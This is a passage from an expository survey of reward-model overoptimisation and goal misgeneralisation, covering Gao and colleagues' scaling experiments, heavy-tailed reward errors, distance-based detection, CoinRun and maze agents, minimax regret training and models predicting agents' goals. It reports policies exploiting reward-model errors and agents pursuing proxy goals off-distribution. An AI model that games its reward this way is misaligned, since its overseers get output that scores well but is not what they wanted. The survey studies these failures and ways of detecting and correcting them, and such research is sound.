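Larger proxy reward models were more robust. Their $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and under reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fitted every size. Halving $\beta$ in the example above would move the peak from $d=2$ to $d=4$ and double its height. More training data also helped, but the pattern was less regular. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one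 with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues explain the curves by two mechanisms. The first is that selection favours responses that score too high by chance, as well as good ones. If errors are random and equally large everywhere, the true reward therefore rises more slowly than the score but never falls, as the last column of the first table shows. They attribute the fall mainly to the second mechanism, in which optimisation moves the responses away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in training but stop improving beyond some length. A similarity-decay law should predict this kind of failure. However, Gao and colleagues inferred this mechanism from the falling curve and did not measure how far the responses were from the training data.

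The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its proxy score was much higher. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The gold model evidently has faults too, and the experiment cannot detect errors that a proxy shares with it.

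### What later experiments changed

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how the best achievable reward depends on the number of comparisons $M$. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

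where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of response quality, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Each extra unit of useful KL divergence then requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

The researchers raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. This score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits explained roughly 95–96%.

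The theory behind this result assumes no similarity between responses. It treats each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. The limit still grows with the square root of KL divergence, as the true reward did at first in the earlier experiments, so a smooth, predictable rise with KL divergence is not evidence that the reward model's accuracy fades with distance. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can bring the gain within a constant factor of the limit. The theory does not explain why true reward falls after its peak.

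Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy instead of training a new one, so their result gives more reason to revise the best-of-$n$ curve than the reinforcement learning curve. They note that earlier work found the same rise and fall with methods such as DPO.

### KL divergence as a distance

KL divergence meets one requirement of a usable law because developers can compute it from the probabilities that two policies assign to responses, without knowing whether any response is good. For a fixed optimisation method, the curves above were also smooth when plotted against KL divergence.

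A given KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under every method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

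One reason is that KL divergence reflects every change in a policy, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a harmless phrase that it previously used once in 1,000 answers. That change alone produces a KL divergence of $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9, the same as choosing the best of about 2,700 responses. Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

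KL divergence from the starting policy is a sensible proxy for distance from the reward model's training data only if the comparisons came from that policy. Developers can collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If they do this $k$ times at equal intervals, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra true reward of $\beta d\log k$. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.25$ and $d=20$, four rounds would raise the true reward from 5 to 12. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, but they did not test it.

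In the 2022 experiments, the usual KL penalty made training converge earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

KL divergence is an average over a policy's responses, so a policy can keep it low by behaving normally almost all the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this is dangerous depends on how quickly large errors in the reward model become rare. An error is *light-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and *heavy-tailed* if that probability falls more slowly.

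Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. The reward model then overrates one response in a million by more than 1,000 points. The average error among these responses is 2,000 points, so a policy that gives them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 20, at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the original policy. A policy that gives responses with errors above a million points once in 100,000 answers gets the same rise at a KL divergence of 0.00015. The average score can be made arbitrarily high while the KL divergence is kept arbitrarily small. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the original.

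If the probability of an error above $t$ is instead $e^{-t}$, giving responses with errors above 1,000 points 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of 9.9, more than 100 times as much. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty eventually raises true quality above any given level. Their result does not rule out a fall in quality before that point, and the first table in this section shows one, even though its errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

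To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with very high scores. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These findings are reassuring about the two models, but they don't cover reward signals from other sources, such as sales or clicks, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

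### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

A reward model's average error depends on the responses in the test data, while the resulting policy's regret depends on the responses the policy ends up giving. The two can therefore be very different. Suppose ordinary responses are all worth 1 point and a reward model gives them a score of 1, but one response in 10,000 is worthless and gets a score of 11. The average error is 0.0011, which would count as excellent on almost any test.

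With a KL penalty, the best policy according to the reward model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/c}$, where $c$ is the weight on the penalty. This policy gives worthless responses 1.5% of the time if $c$ is 2, 69% of the time if $c$ is 1, and almost always if $c$ is 0.5. The regret rises from 0.015 to almost 1 while the reward model's error stays the same. A low average error therefore guarantees low regret only if the penalty is strong enough, or if the error is also low on every response that optimisation could make common.

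Experiments with language models give similar results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead, because training applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's own responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies with different reward models and tested which measure of accuracy best predicted the improvement in true reward. Accuracy on the prompts used for policy training was much more predictive than accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2. Benchmark accuracy was negatively correlated with the improvement, so developers who chose the highest-scoring reward model would often have chosen a poor one.

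### Distance inside the reward model

Developers can measure how unusual a policy's responses are in the reward model's embedding, instead of how much the policy's probabilities have changed. *InfoRM* (2024) proposed a reward model whose embedding makes this easier. The network adds random noise to its embedding before computing a score, and training penalises it for the information the embedding retains about the response. Training therefore favours embeddings that keep only information that helps to predict preferences.

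Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed the method further by computing the Mahalanobis distance of each response from the starting policy's responses in the compressed embedding. GPT-4 separately identified overoptimised responses by signs such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point. Across four language models and 15 datasets, those responses had much larger distances than the trained policies' normal responses. Responses counted as outliers if they were at a distance that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should reach by chance. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

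This result depends heavily on the choice of embedding space and distance measure. In a standard reward model's embedding, outliers were not a reliable sign of overoptimisation. Even in the compressed embedding, the groups overlapped under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for almost every response. The method also gives no length scale for the reward model's accuracy, because the researchers identified which responses were outliers but did not measure how error grows with distance.

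Compression also improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. For reward models based on Llama 2 7B, accuracy on a familiar test of helpfulness was 73.7% with compression and 73.6% without it. But compression raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% on RewardBench, and from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For the newer Qwen2.5 7B, the gains on unfamiliar tests were smaller, between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points.

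Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during policy training. They show that, under certain assumptions, this amounts to *pessimism*, or scoring a response by a cautious estimate of its reward. They use the same kind of error bound as the linear theory of Zhu and colleagues, but replace the spread of differences between compared responses with the spread of the starting policy's responses. This replacement is valid if the compared responses are independent samples from that policy.

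Developers can also be cautious by using an ensemble, which means training several reward models and combining their scores. They might take the average or the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. If three models score a response 4, 4 and 1, the average is 3 and the lowest is 1. Combining scores helps with errors that differ between the models but not with those they share. If all three models score long answers too highly, the combined score for a long, empty answer will also be too high.

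The next table compares the compressed reward model with these alternatives, using policies based on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged the responses, and each figure is the win rate of the policy trained with the compressed model, counting a tie as half a win. The harmlessness prompts test how policies handle harmful requests.

| Opponent's training | Helpfulness: compressed | Helpfulness: with distance penalty | Harmlessness: compressed | Harmlessness: with distance penalty |
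| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reward model | 72% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Standard with KL penalty | 77% | 78% | 53% | 63% |
| Ensemble, average score | 67% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 63% | 64% | 66% | 68% |

The KL penalty was the weakest baseline on helpfulness and the strongest on harmlessness. Miao and colleagues explain that it stabilises training but keeps the policy too close to its starting point to improve much. Overoptimisation was worse on the harmlessness prompts, so stability helped more there. Without the distance penalty, the compressed reward model lost slightly to the KL penalty on harmlessness, with win rates of 46% for Qwen2.5 7B and 49% for Llama 3 8B.

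These comparisons have no gold score. GPT-4 rated the quality of the responses and also labelled which ones were overoptimised, so its errors could affect both results. The outlier share would be most useful as a warning to stop training, provided it rises before response quality falls.

### A faulty reward and a misgeneralised goal

Overoptimisation results from a faulty reward signal, whereas goal misgeneralisation occurs under a correct one. In the 2022 experiments, the policy improved at earning the proxy reward, but the gold score fell because the proxy rewarded the wrong responses.

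Researchers can distinguish a faulty reward from goal misgeneralisation by checking the rewards the policy received during training. If trustworthy judges disagree with the rewards for the policy's own responses, the reward is at fault, and training on corrected rewards can change the behaviour. The same check would have found no errors in the CoinRun agent's rewards, because the agent did collect the coin in training. Correcting its behaviour therefore requires new training situations.

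The terminology can obscure this difference. Miao and colleagues use "reward misgeneralization" for a reward model's reliance on features such as length, which gives the policy an incorrect reward. A policy could have both faults. It might learn from such a reward model to give long answers and then, in a new setting, pursue length in ways that even that reward model would score badly.

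## Policies that keep their skills and pursue another goal

In the best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, the training reward contains no errors. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels at random so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. After training, the researchers changed one feature of the levels.

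| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun: reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze, first version: reach the cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version: reach a yellow diagonal line | Line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
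| Keys and chests: open chests, using up one key for each | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The agents kept their skills. In CoinRun, for instance, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles to reach the end. In the second maze, whether the agent failed depends on what the designers wanted, since the training reward fits both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". In the last task, the agent went out of its way to collect spare keys, though they earned no reward. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen.

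More than one proxy goal can explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been running to the right or heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, so "move right" fits better. Training also involves a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's learning. Its predictions peaked just before the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them across 950 images. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same levels and reward. The distance between the training and test images is the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference.

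To check whether such behaviour is goal-directed, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following fixed rules without a goal. The goal-directed explanation had a probability of 99.99% when the path led to the goal's old location, and 7% when the agent started in a new place and got stuck. The method distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability failure in a small grid, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

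In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. When they made the coin invisible to an agent trained in the original way, its reward hardly changed, so the agent had apparently collected coins only when it happened to run into them. The first maze needed more variety, because agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

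### A misleading partner and a vanished threat

Two examples from Shah and colleagues involve other kinds of shift. In the first, an agent in a three-dimensional world earns rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses points for visiting the wrong one. The order changes from game to game, but in training the agent often had a partner that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited them in a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy, even though the penalties were among its inputs. The agent came from an earlier project on learning by imitation, and nobody had designed it to misgeneralise.

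When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it was much less harmful because an agent that does nothing loses no points.

In the other example, the agent itself caused the shift. It moved around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one for each collision with a monster. Shields earned nothing, but a monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. The agent trained in 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were nearly always worth having. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step games had experienced the world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step games.

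The agent only partly lost the goal. It collected too many shields, but fewer than it would have if it had always preferred them to apples. Its training also contained some evidence against the proxy, because it had received rewards for apples and never for shields.

### Distance and disagreement between goals

Suppose the coin covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image. Moving it changes at most 32 of the 4,096 pixels, less than 1%. A new background could change most of the image, but an agent that runs to the right will still collect the coin if it is still at the end of the level.

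| Change | Effect on the image | Do the two goals conflict? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin moved to the middle | Small | Yes | Skill kept, goal lost |
| New level layout, coin still at the end | Large | No | Intended behaviour |
| Partner takes the wrong route | Small | Yes | Skill kept, goal lost |
| View turned upside down | Large | No | Skill lost |

Loss of the intended goal depends on whether the new situation is a distinguishing environment, meaning one where the intended and learned goals call for different behaviour. Ranking situations by how much the image changes gives the wrong order for this failure. If the goals agree, an agent that competently pursues either one does what the designers wanted, however unfamiliar the scene. None of these experiments tested a background unlike any in training. Such a background might have caused a capability failure, but it could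 not have made a competent agent run past the coin while the coin was at the end.

We can express this using $G(d)$, the probability that a system's behaviour at distance $d$, when competent, serves the intended goal. Let $q(d)$ be the share of situations at that distance in which pursuing the proxy defeats the intended goal, and let $m(d)$ be the share of those situations in which the policy pursues the proxy. If the policy otherwise serves the intended goal, then

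$$G(d)=1-q(d)\,m(d)$$

Suppose the policy always pursues the proxy, so $m$ is 1. If every test at a small distance moves the coin, while most tests at a large distance only change the background, $q$ might be 100% at the small distance and 5% at the large one. The intended goal would then appear to be lost at the small distance and 95% intact at the large one. Because $q$ depends on the two goals and on which situations occur, there is no general reason for it to change smoothly with distance, and a similarity-decay law could at most describe $m$.

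### The ambiguity lemma

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives conditions under which goal misgeneralisation is possible without mentioning distance. Let $S$ be the set of distributions of situations available in training, $U$ the training reward and $\tilde U$ the reward for another goal. Training is *ambiguous* between them if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $S$,

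$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U]=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U]$$

That is, exactly the same policies are best for both goals. The goals *substantially diverge* if, in at least one possible distribution, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$. By the lemma, if training is ambiguous between two substantially diverging goals, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally throughout $S$, then the method may return an agent that misgeneralises its goal outside $S$.

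Because of the ambiguity, an agent that follows the best policy for $\tilde U$ in every distribution is also optimal for $U$ throughout $S$, so the training method may return it. The distribution in which the goals diverge must lie outside $S$, and there the agent is optimal for $\tilde U$ but does very badly on $U$.

That distribution could be very close to the training data. The paper's example is a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes during training. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" then give the same answers on the training data. The answers differ when code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, and such code might differ from a correct version by a single character.

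The lemma's condition is stricter than necessary, since the shield-collecting agent misgeneralised even though its training contained some evidence against the proxy. The lemma also establishes only what training may produce. Langosco and colleagues expect real training methods to favour proxies that are simpler or that provide more frequent rewards, as keys do compared with opened chests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies how to predict the outcome from an agent's training.

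### A distance that weights the goal

A defender of the similarity-decay law can reply that pixel distance is the wrong measure. Shepard did not use physical distance between stimuli either. A suitable distance would give little weight to the background and a lot to features that matter for the goal, such as the gap between the coin and the end of the level. Levels with a moved coin would then be far from the training data, and levels with only a new background would be close to it. Mahalanobis distance can give such weights automatically, as in the earlier example, if the embedding represents the positions of the coin and the end of the level.

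I think this is the best reply available, but it makes the law depend on prior knowledge of the goals.

Many features of CoinRun stay constant during training. A developer who knows to weight the coin's position when measuring distance from training has already found an environment that distinguishes between the possible goals. Testing the agent there would be simpler than measuring how far that environment is from the training ones.

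Reasoning about the task can reveal the conflict before any failure occurs. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of the first maze task and examples of the agent's routes, then asked how training might lead the agent to the wrong goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the fact that nothing in training separated the cheese from its location. The maze was already a published example of goal misgeneralisation, so it may have been in GPT-4's training data.

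GPT-4 next compared pairs of the agent's routes through mazes where the cheese had been moved. The researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it to continue training the agent in the original mazes. This improved the agent's performance in mazes with moved cheese for seven of the ten sizes of training region. It made no difference when the cheese had only one possible position in training, as the lemma would suggest. In those training mazes, a route to the corner is also a route to the cheese, so even a better reward model would not penalise the agent for heading to the corner.

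### Spatial distance and the choice of goal

Distance helps predict behaviour when the goals conflict. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

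The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Removing mazes with cheese in the training region left 5,239. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. They tested each model on mazes they had not used to fit it.

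| Predictor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None: always predict that the agent reaches the cheese | 71.4% |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square | 76.1% |
| Number of steps from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% |
| Distance to the corner and both distances to the decision square | 82.4% |

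Together, the three distances removed more than a third of the baseline's errors. The straight-line distance from the decision square still improved the predictions when the researchers controlled for the number of steps, even though the agent cannot walk through walls. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, and describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context.

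This is some of the best evidence for a decay law that applies to goals, since $m$ seems to rise as the cheese moves away from its old location. But only the distance to the corner measures how far a maze is from the training data, while the other two describe the layout of the maze around the agent. Logistic regression also assumes a smooth curve, so its success does not establish the curve's shape. Finally, the researchers kept only mazes with a decision square, which are those where the goals conflict.

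The network represents the cheese's position, even though the agent often ignores the cheese. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or grids of internal activations, that track this position. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacements came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. An embedding from this network would therefore contain the cheese's position, which a goal-weighted distance needs.

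### Training on the situations with the largest losses

Instead of measuring distance, developers can search for situations in which the policy has high regret. If $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret under whichever mix of levels is worst for it:

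$$\min_\pi\,\max_\Lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

where $\Lambda$ is the mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of levels it meets after training. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero under the worst mix has at most that much regret under every other mix.

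In the earlier example, only one training situation in a thousand was distinguishing, so ordinary training could fail to correct a policy that pursued the proxy everywhere. Under minimax regret, an algorithm called the adversary can choose a mix of only distinguishing levels, where that policy's loss could be as high as 1.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires the reward to be correct in those levels. An adversary could not have prepared Alice's assistant for the pandemic if the simulator could not represent one.

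Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared minimax methods with *domain randomisation*, which draws levels from the fixed mix.

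With domain randomisation, agents misgeneralised in the corner and keys tasks until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training mix. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralisation. The minimax methods usually trained on a much higher proportion of distinguishing levels than the mix contained, and in the corner task they all preserved the intended goal at 1%. The strongest version created new levels by editing existing ones and had access to the best possible return in each level. It preserved the intended goal in every task at every share above zero.

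That knowledge is rarely available outside a simple simulator. A more practical version estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return with the highest it had ever achieved in the level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than domain randomisation in keys and chests. Agents rarely opened many of the scarce chests by chance, so the estimate could understate how much better they could have done. When the training levels included no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the edits could create some.

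The results for domain randomisation also count against a goal-weighted distance. Suppose a feature is 1 if the cheese is away from its usual place and 0 otherwise, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels has the value 1. The Mahalanobis distance of such a level from the training average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

This distance is 9.9 when $\alpha$ is 1% and 3 when it is 10%. At 1%, moved cheese is therefore equally distant in the corner and dish tasks, but agents kept the intended goal only in the dish task. Nearest-neighbour distance does not distinguish the tasks either, because agents in both had already trained on levels of this kind. A law based on either distance would need a separate length scale for each task, even though both involve a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

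### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Developers cannot train an agent in every environment that would distinguish the intended goal from other goals, so some researchers propose that agents recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. The agent might refuse to act and ask a supervisor, who can supply information about the intended goal that the training data lack. This works only if the agent detects the unfamiliar situation before it makes a serious mistake.

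In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a signal of unfamiliarity crossed a threshold, the mentor chose the next action. They set the thresholds from the signal's values in training and compared methods at the same rate of help requests.

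Five of the signals measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Each worked better than giving the agent no help, but the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the wall at the end and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle, because running right had always been correct and it had no reason to be uncertain.

The researchers also trained an anomaly detector on familiar observations, using either the raw images or the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. The image-based detector was only slightly better than the uncertainty signals, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The activation-based detector did better and triggered requests for help throughout the level, but these requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

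Asking the mentor for help at random worked about as well as asking when an anomaly detector fired, and clearly better than relying on the uncertainty signals. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they also came early in the level, while the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin. If a signal improves on getting no help, that is therefore weak evidence that it detects the relevant change.

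The researchers also trained two systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than any other method, which shows that better timing was possible. Real developers, however, would not have access to the test situations.

| Input to the system | Help requested when the coin was present | Help requested when it was absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
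| The agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The system given raw images learned to ask about the coin, while the one given the agent's activations asked near ledges, which worked because many coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin at all. This is consistent with the critic's insensitivity to the coin, and networks tend to discard features that a shortcut makes unnecessary. The maze agent did represent its cheese, but during its training the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, so the agent had to see it to find its exact position.

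If the CoinRun agent's activations do not encode the coin, no reweighting of them can place a level with a moved coin far from the training levels. An agent could instead ask for help when a level has lasted unusually long, which requires no measure of distance. By then it would usually have run past the coin. This matters little in a game where the agent can walk back, but help would come too late in settings where the first mistake is irreversible.

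## Predicting an agent's goals from its training history

An agent that learns to reach a red cross might have learned to go to red things or to go to crosses, and a developer can't tell which from its behaviour in training. But the developer may also know how similar agents generalised after other kinds of training.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, asked whether training favours simple goals by default. Simplicity doesn't predict which goal the agent learns in the red cross case, because "go to red things" and "go to crosses" each mention one feature. The goal may depend on which feature the network learns faster. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) measured this, and is probably the most direct test so far of whether similarity predicts the goal an agent pursues off-distribution.

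### The experiment

Brown and Young trained agents in random mazes on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent and its goal started in random squares, so location could not become a proxy for the goal the way it did in CoinRun. The goal was one of 12 coloured shapes, made by combining three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Some agents trained on a single goal, and others on one goal and then a second. In some cases the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object other than the goal.

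The researchers then gave each of the 298 agents a choice between two objects. They added the colour green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond, none of which had appeared in training. With these additions, there were four colours and six shapes, which make 24 objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

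Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, summarise each agent's choices. The Elo system is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. An object that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of the time, and one that leads by 400 points wins 91% of the time. "Neither object" counts as a competitor with a score of zero, so the agent usually fails to reach an object with a negative score.

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences.

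An agent can reach an object without pursuing it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that, in a smaller maze, agents heading for a yellow line stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent that reaches neither object might not have either as a goal, or might be stuck because it lacks the skill to reach them.

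### What the agents preferred

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. The maze walls were also black, and agents with black goals generalised by shape instead.

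Brown and Young found that agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds compared with an agent trained only on the red cross.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, training on a red cross increased the preference for crosses much more in a new agent than in one that already pursued a red object of another shape. A shape therefore had more influence if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

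Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a tone to the light, the rat learns little about the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this by making learning proportional to surprise. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so the food is little surprise when the tone is added. Brown and Young's model works in much the same way.

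### Latent policy gradients

*Latent policy gradients* predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. The method simulates training with ten numbers in place of the real network's 4.8 million parameters.

Each object has a list of features, $\phi$, with ten entries for the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. The ten numbers that stand in for the network form a second list, $w$. A fixed matrix $S$, the *saliency matrix*, connects the two lists and gives the object's value to the agent:

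$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

The *preference function* turns values into choices. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a training stage with one goal and no distractor, the method repeatedly adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J=\Pi+\tau\,h(\Pi)$$

where $\Pi$ is the probability of reaching the goal and $h$ is its entropy, which is highest at 50%. The entropy term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The direction of steepest increase is

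$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,\Pi\,(1-\Pi)\,S^\top\phi$$

where $\phi$ and $v$ belong to the goal. The change in $w$ is always along $S^\top\phi$, and it stops when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$. For a second stage, the method starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced and repeats the process with the new goal.

All 298 agents share the same $S$, $\tau$ and starting value for $w$. These three contain 57 adjustable numbers in total, which the researchers fitted to about 82,000 observed sets of choices. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so simulated training stops at a value of 1.43, where the agent reaches its goal 81% of the time.

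At each stage, the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, and training projects $w$ onto it, which means moving $w$ to the nearest point. An early goal can persist because a later stage changes $w$ only as much as the new goal requires.

### Similarity to the trained goal

If $w$ starts at zero and the agent trains on a goal with features $\phi$, another object with features $\phi'$ ends up with the value

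$$v'=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'^\top SS^\top\phi}{\phi^\top SS^\top\phi}$$

The matrix $SS^\top$ measures similarity between features. Its diagonal entries give each feature's weight, and its other entries describe how training on one feature affects the value of another.

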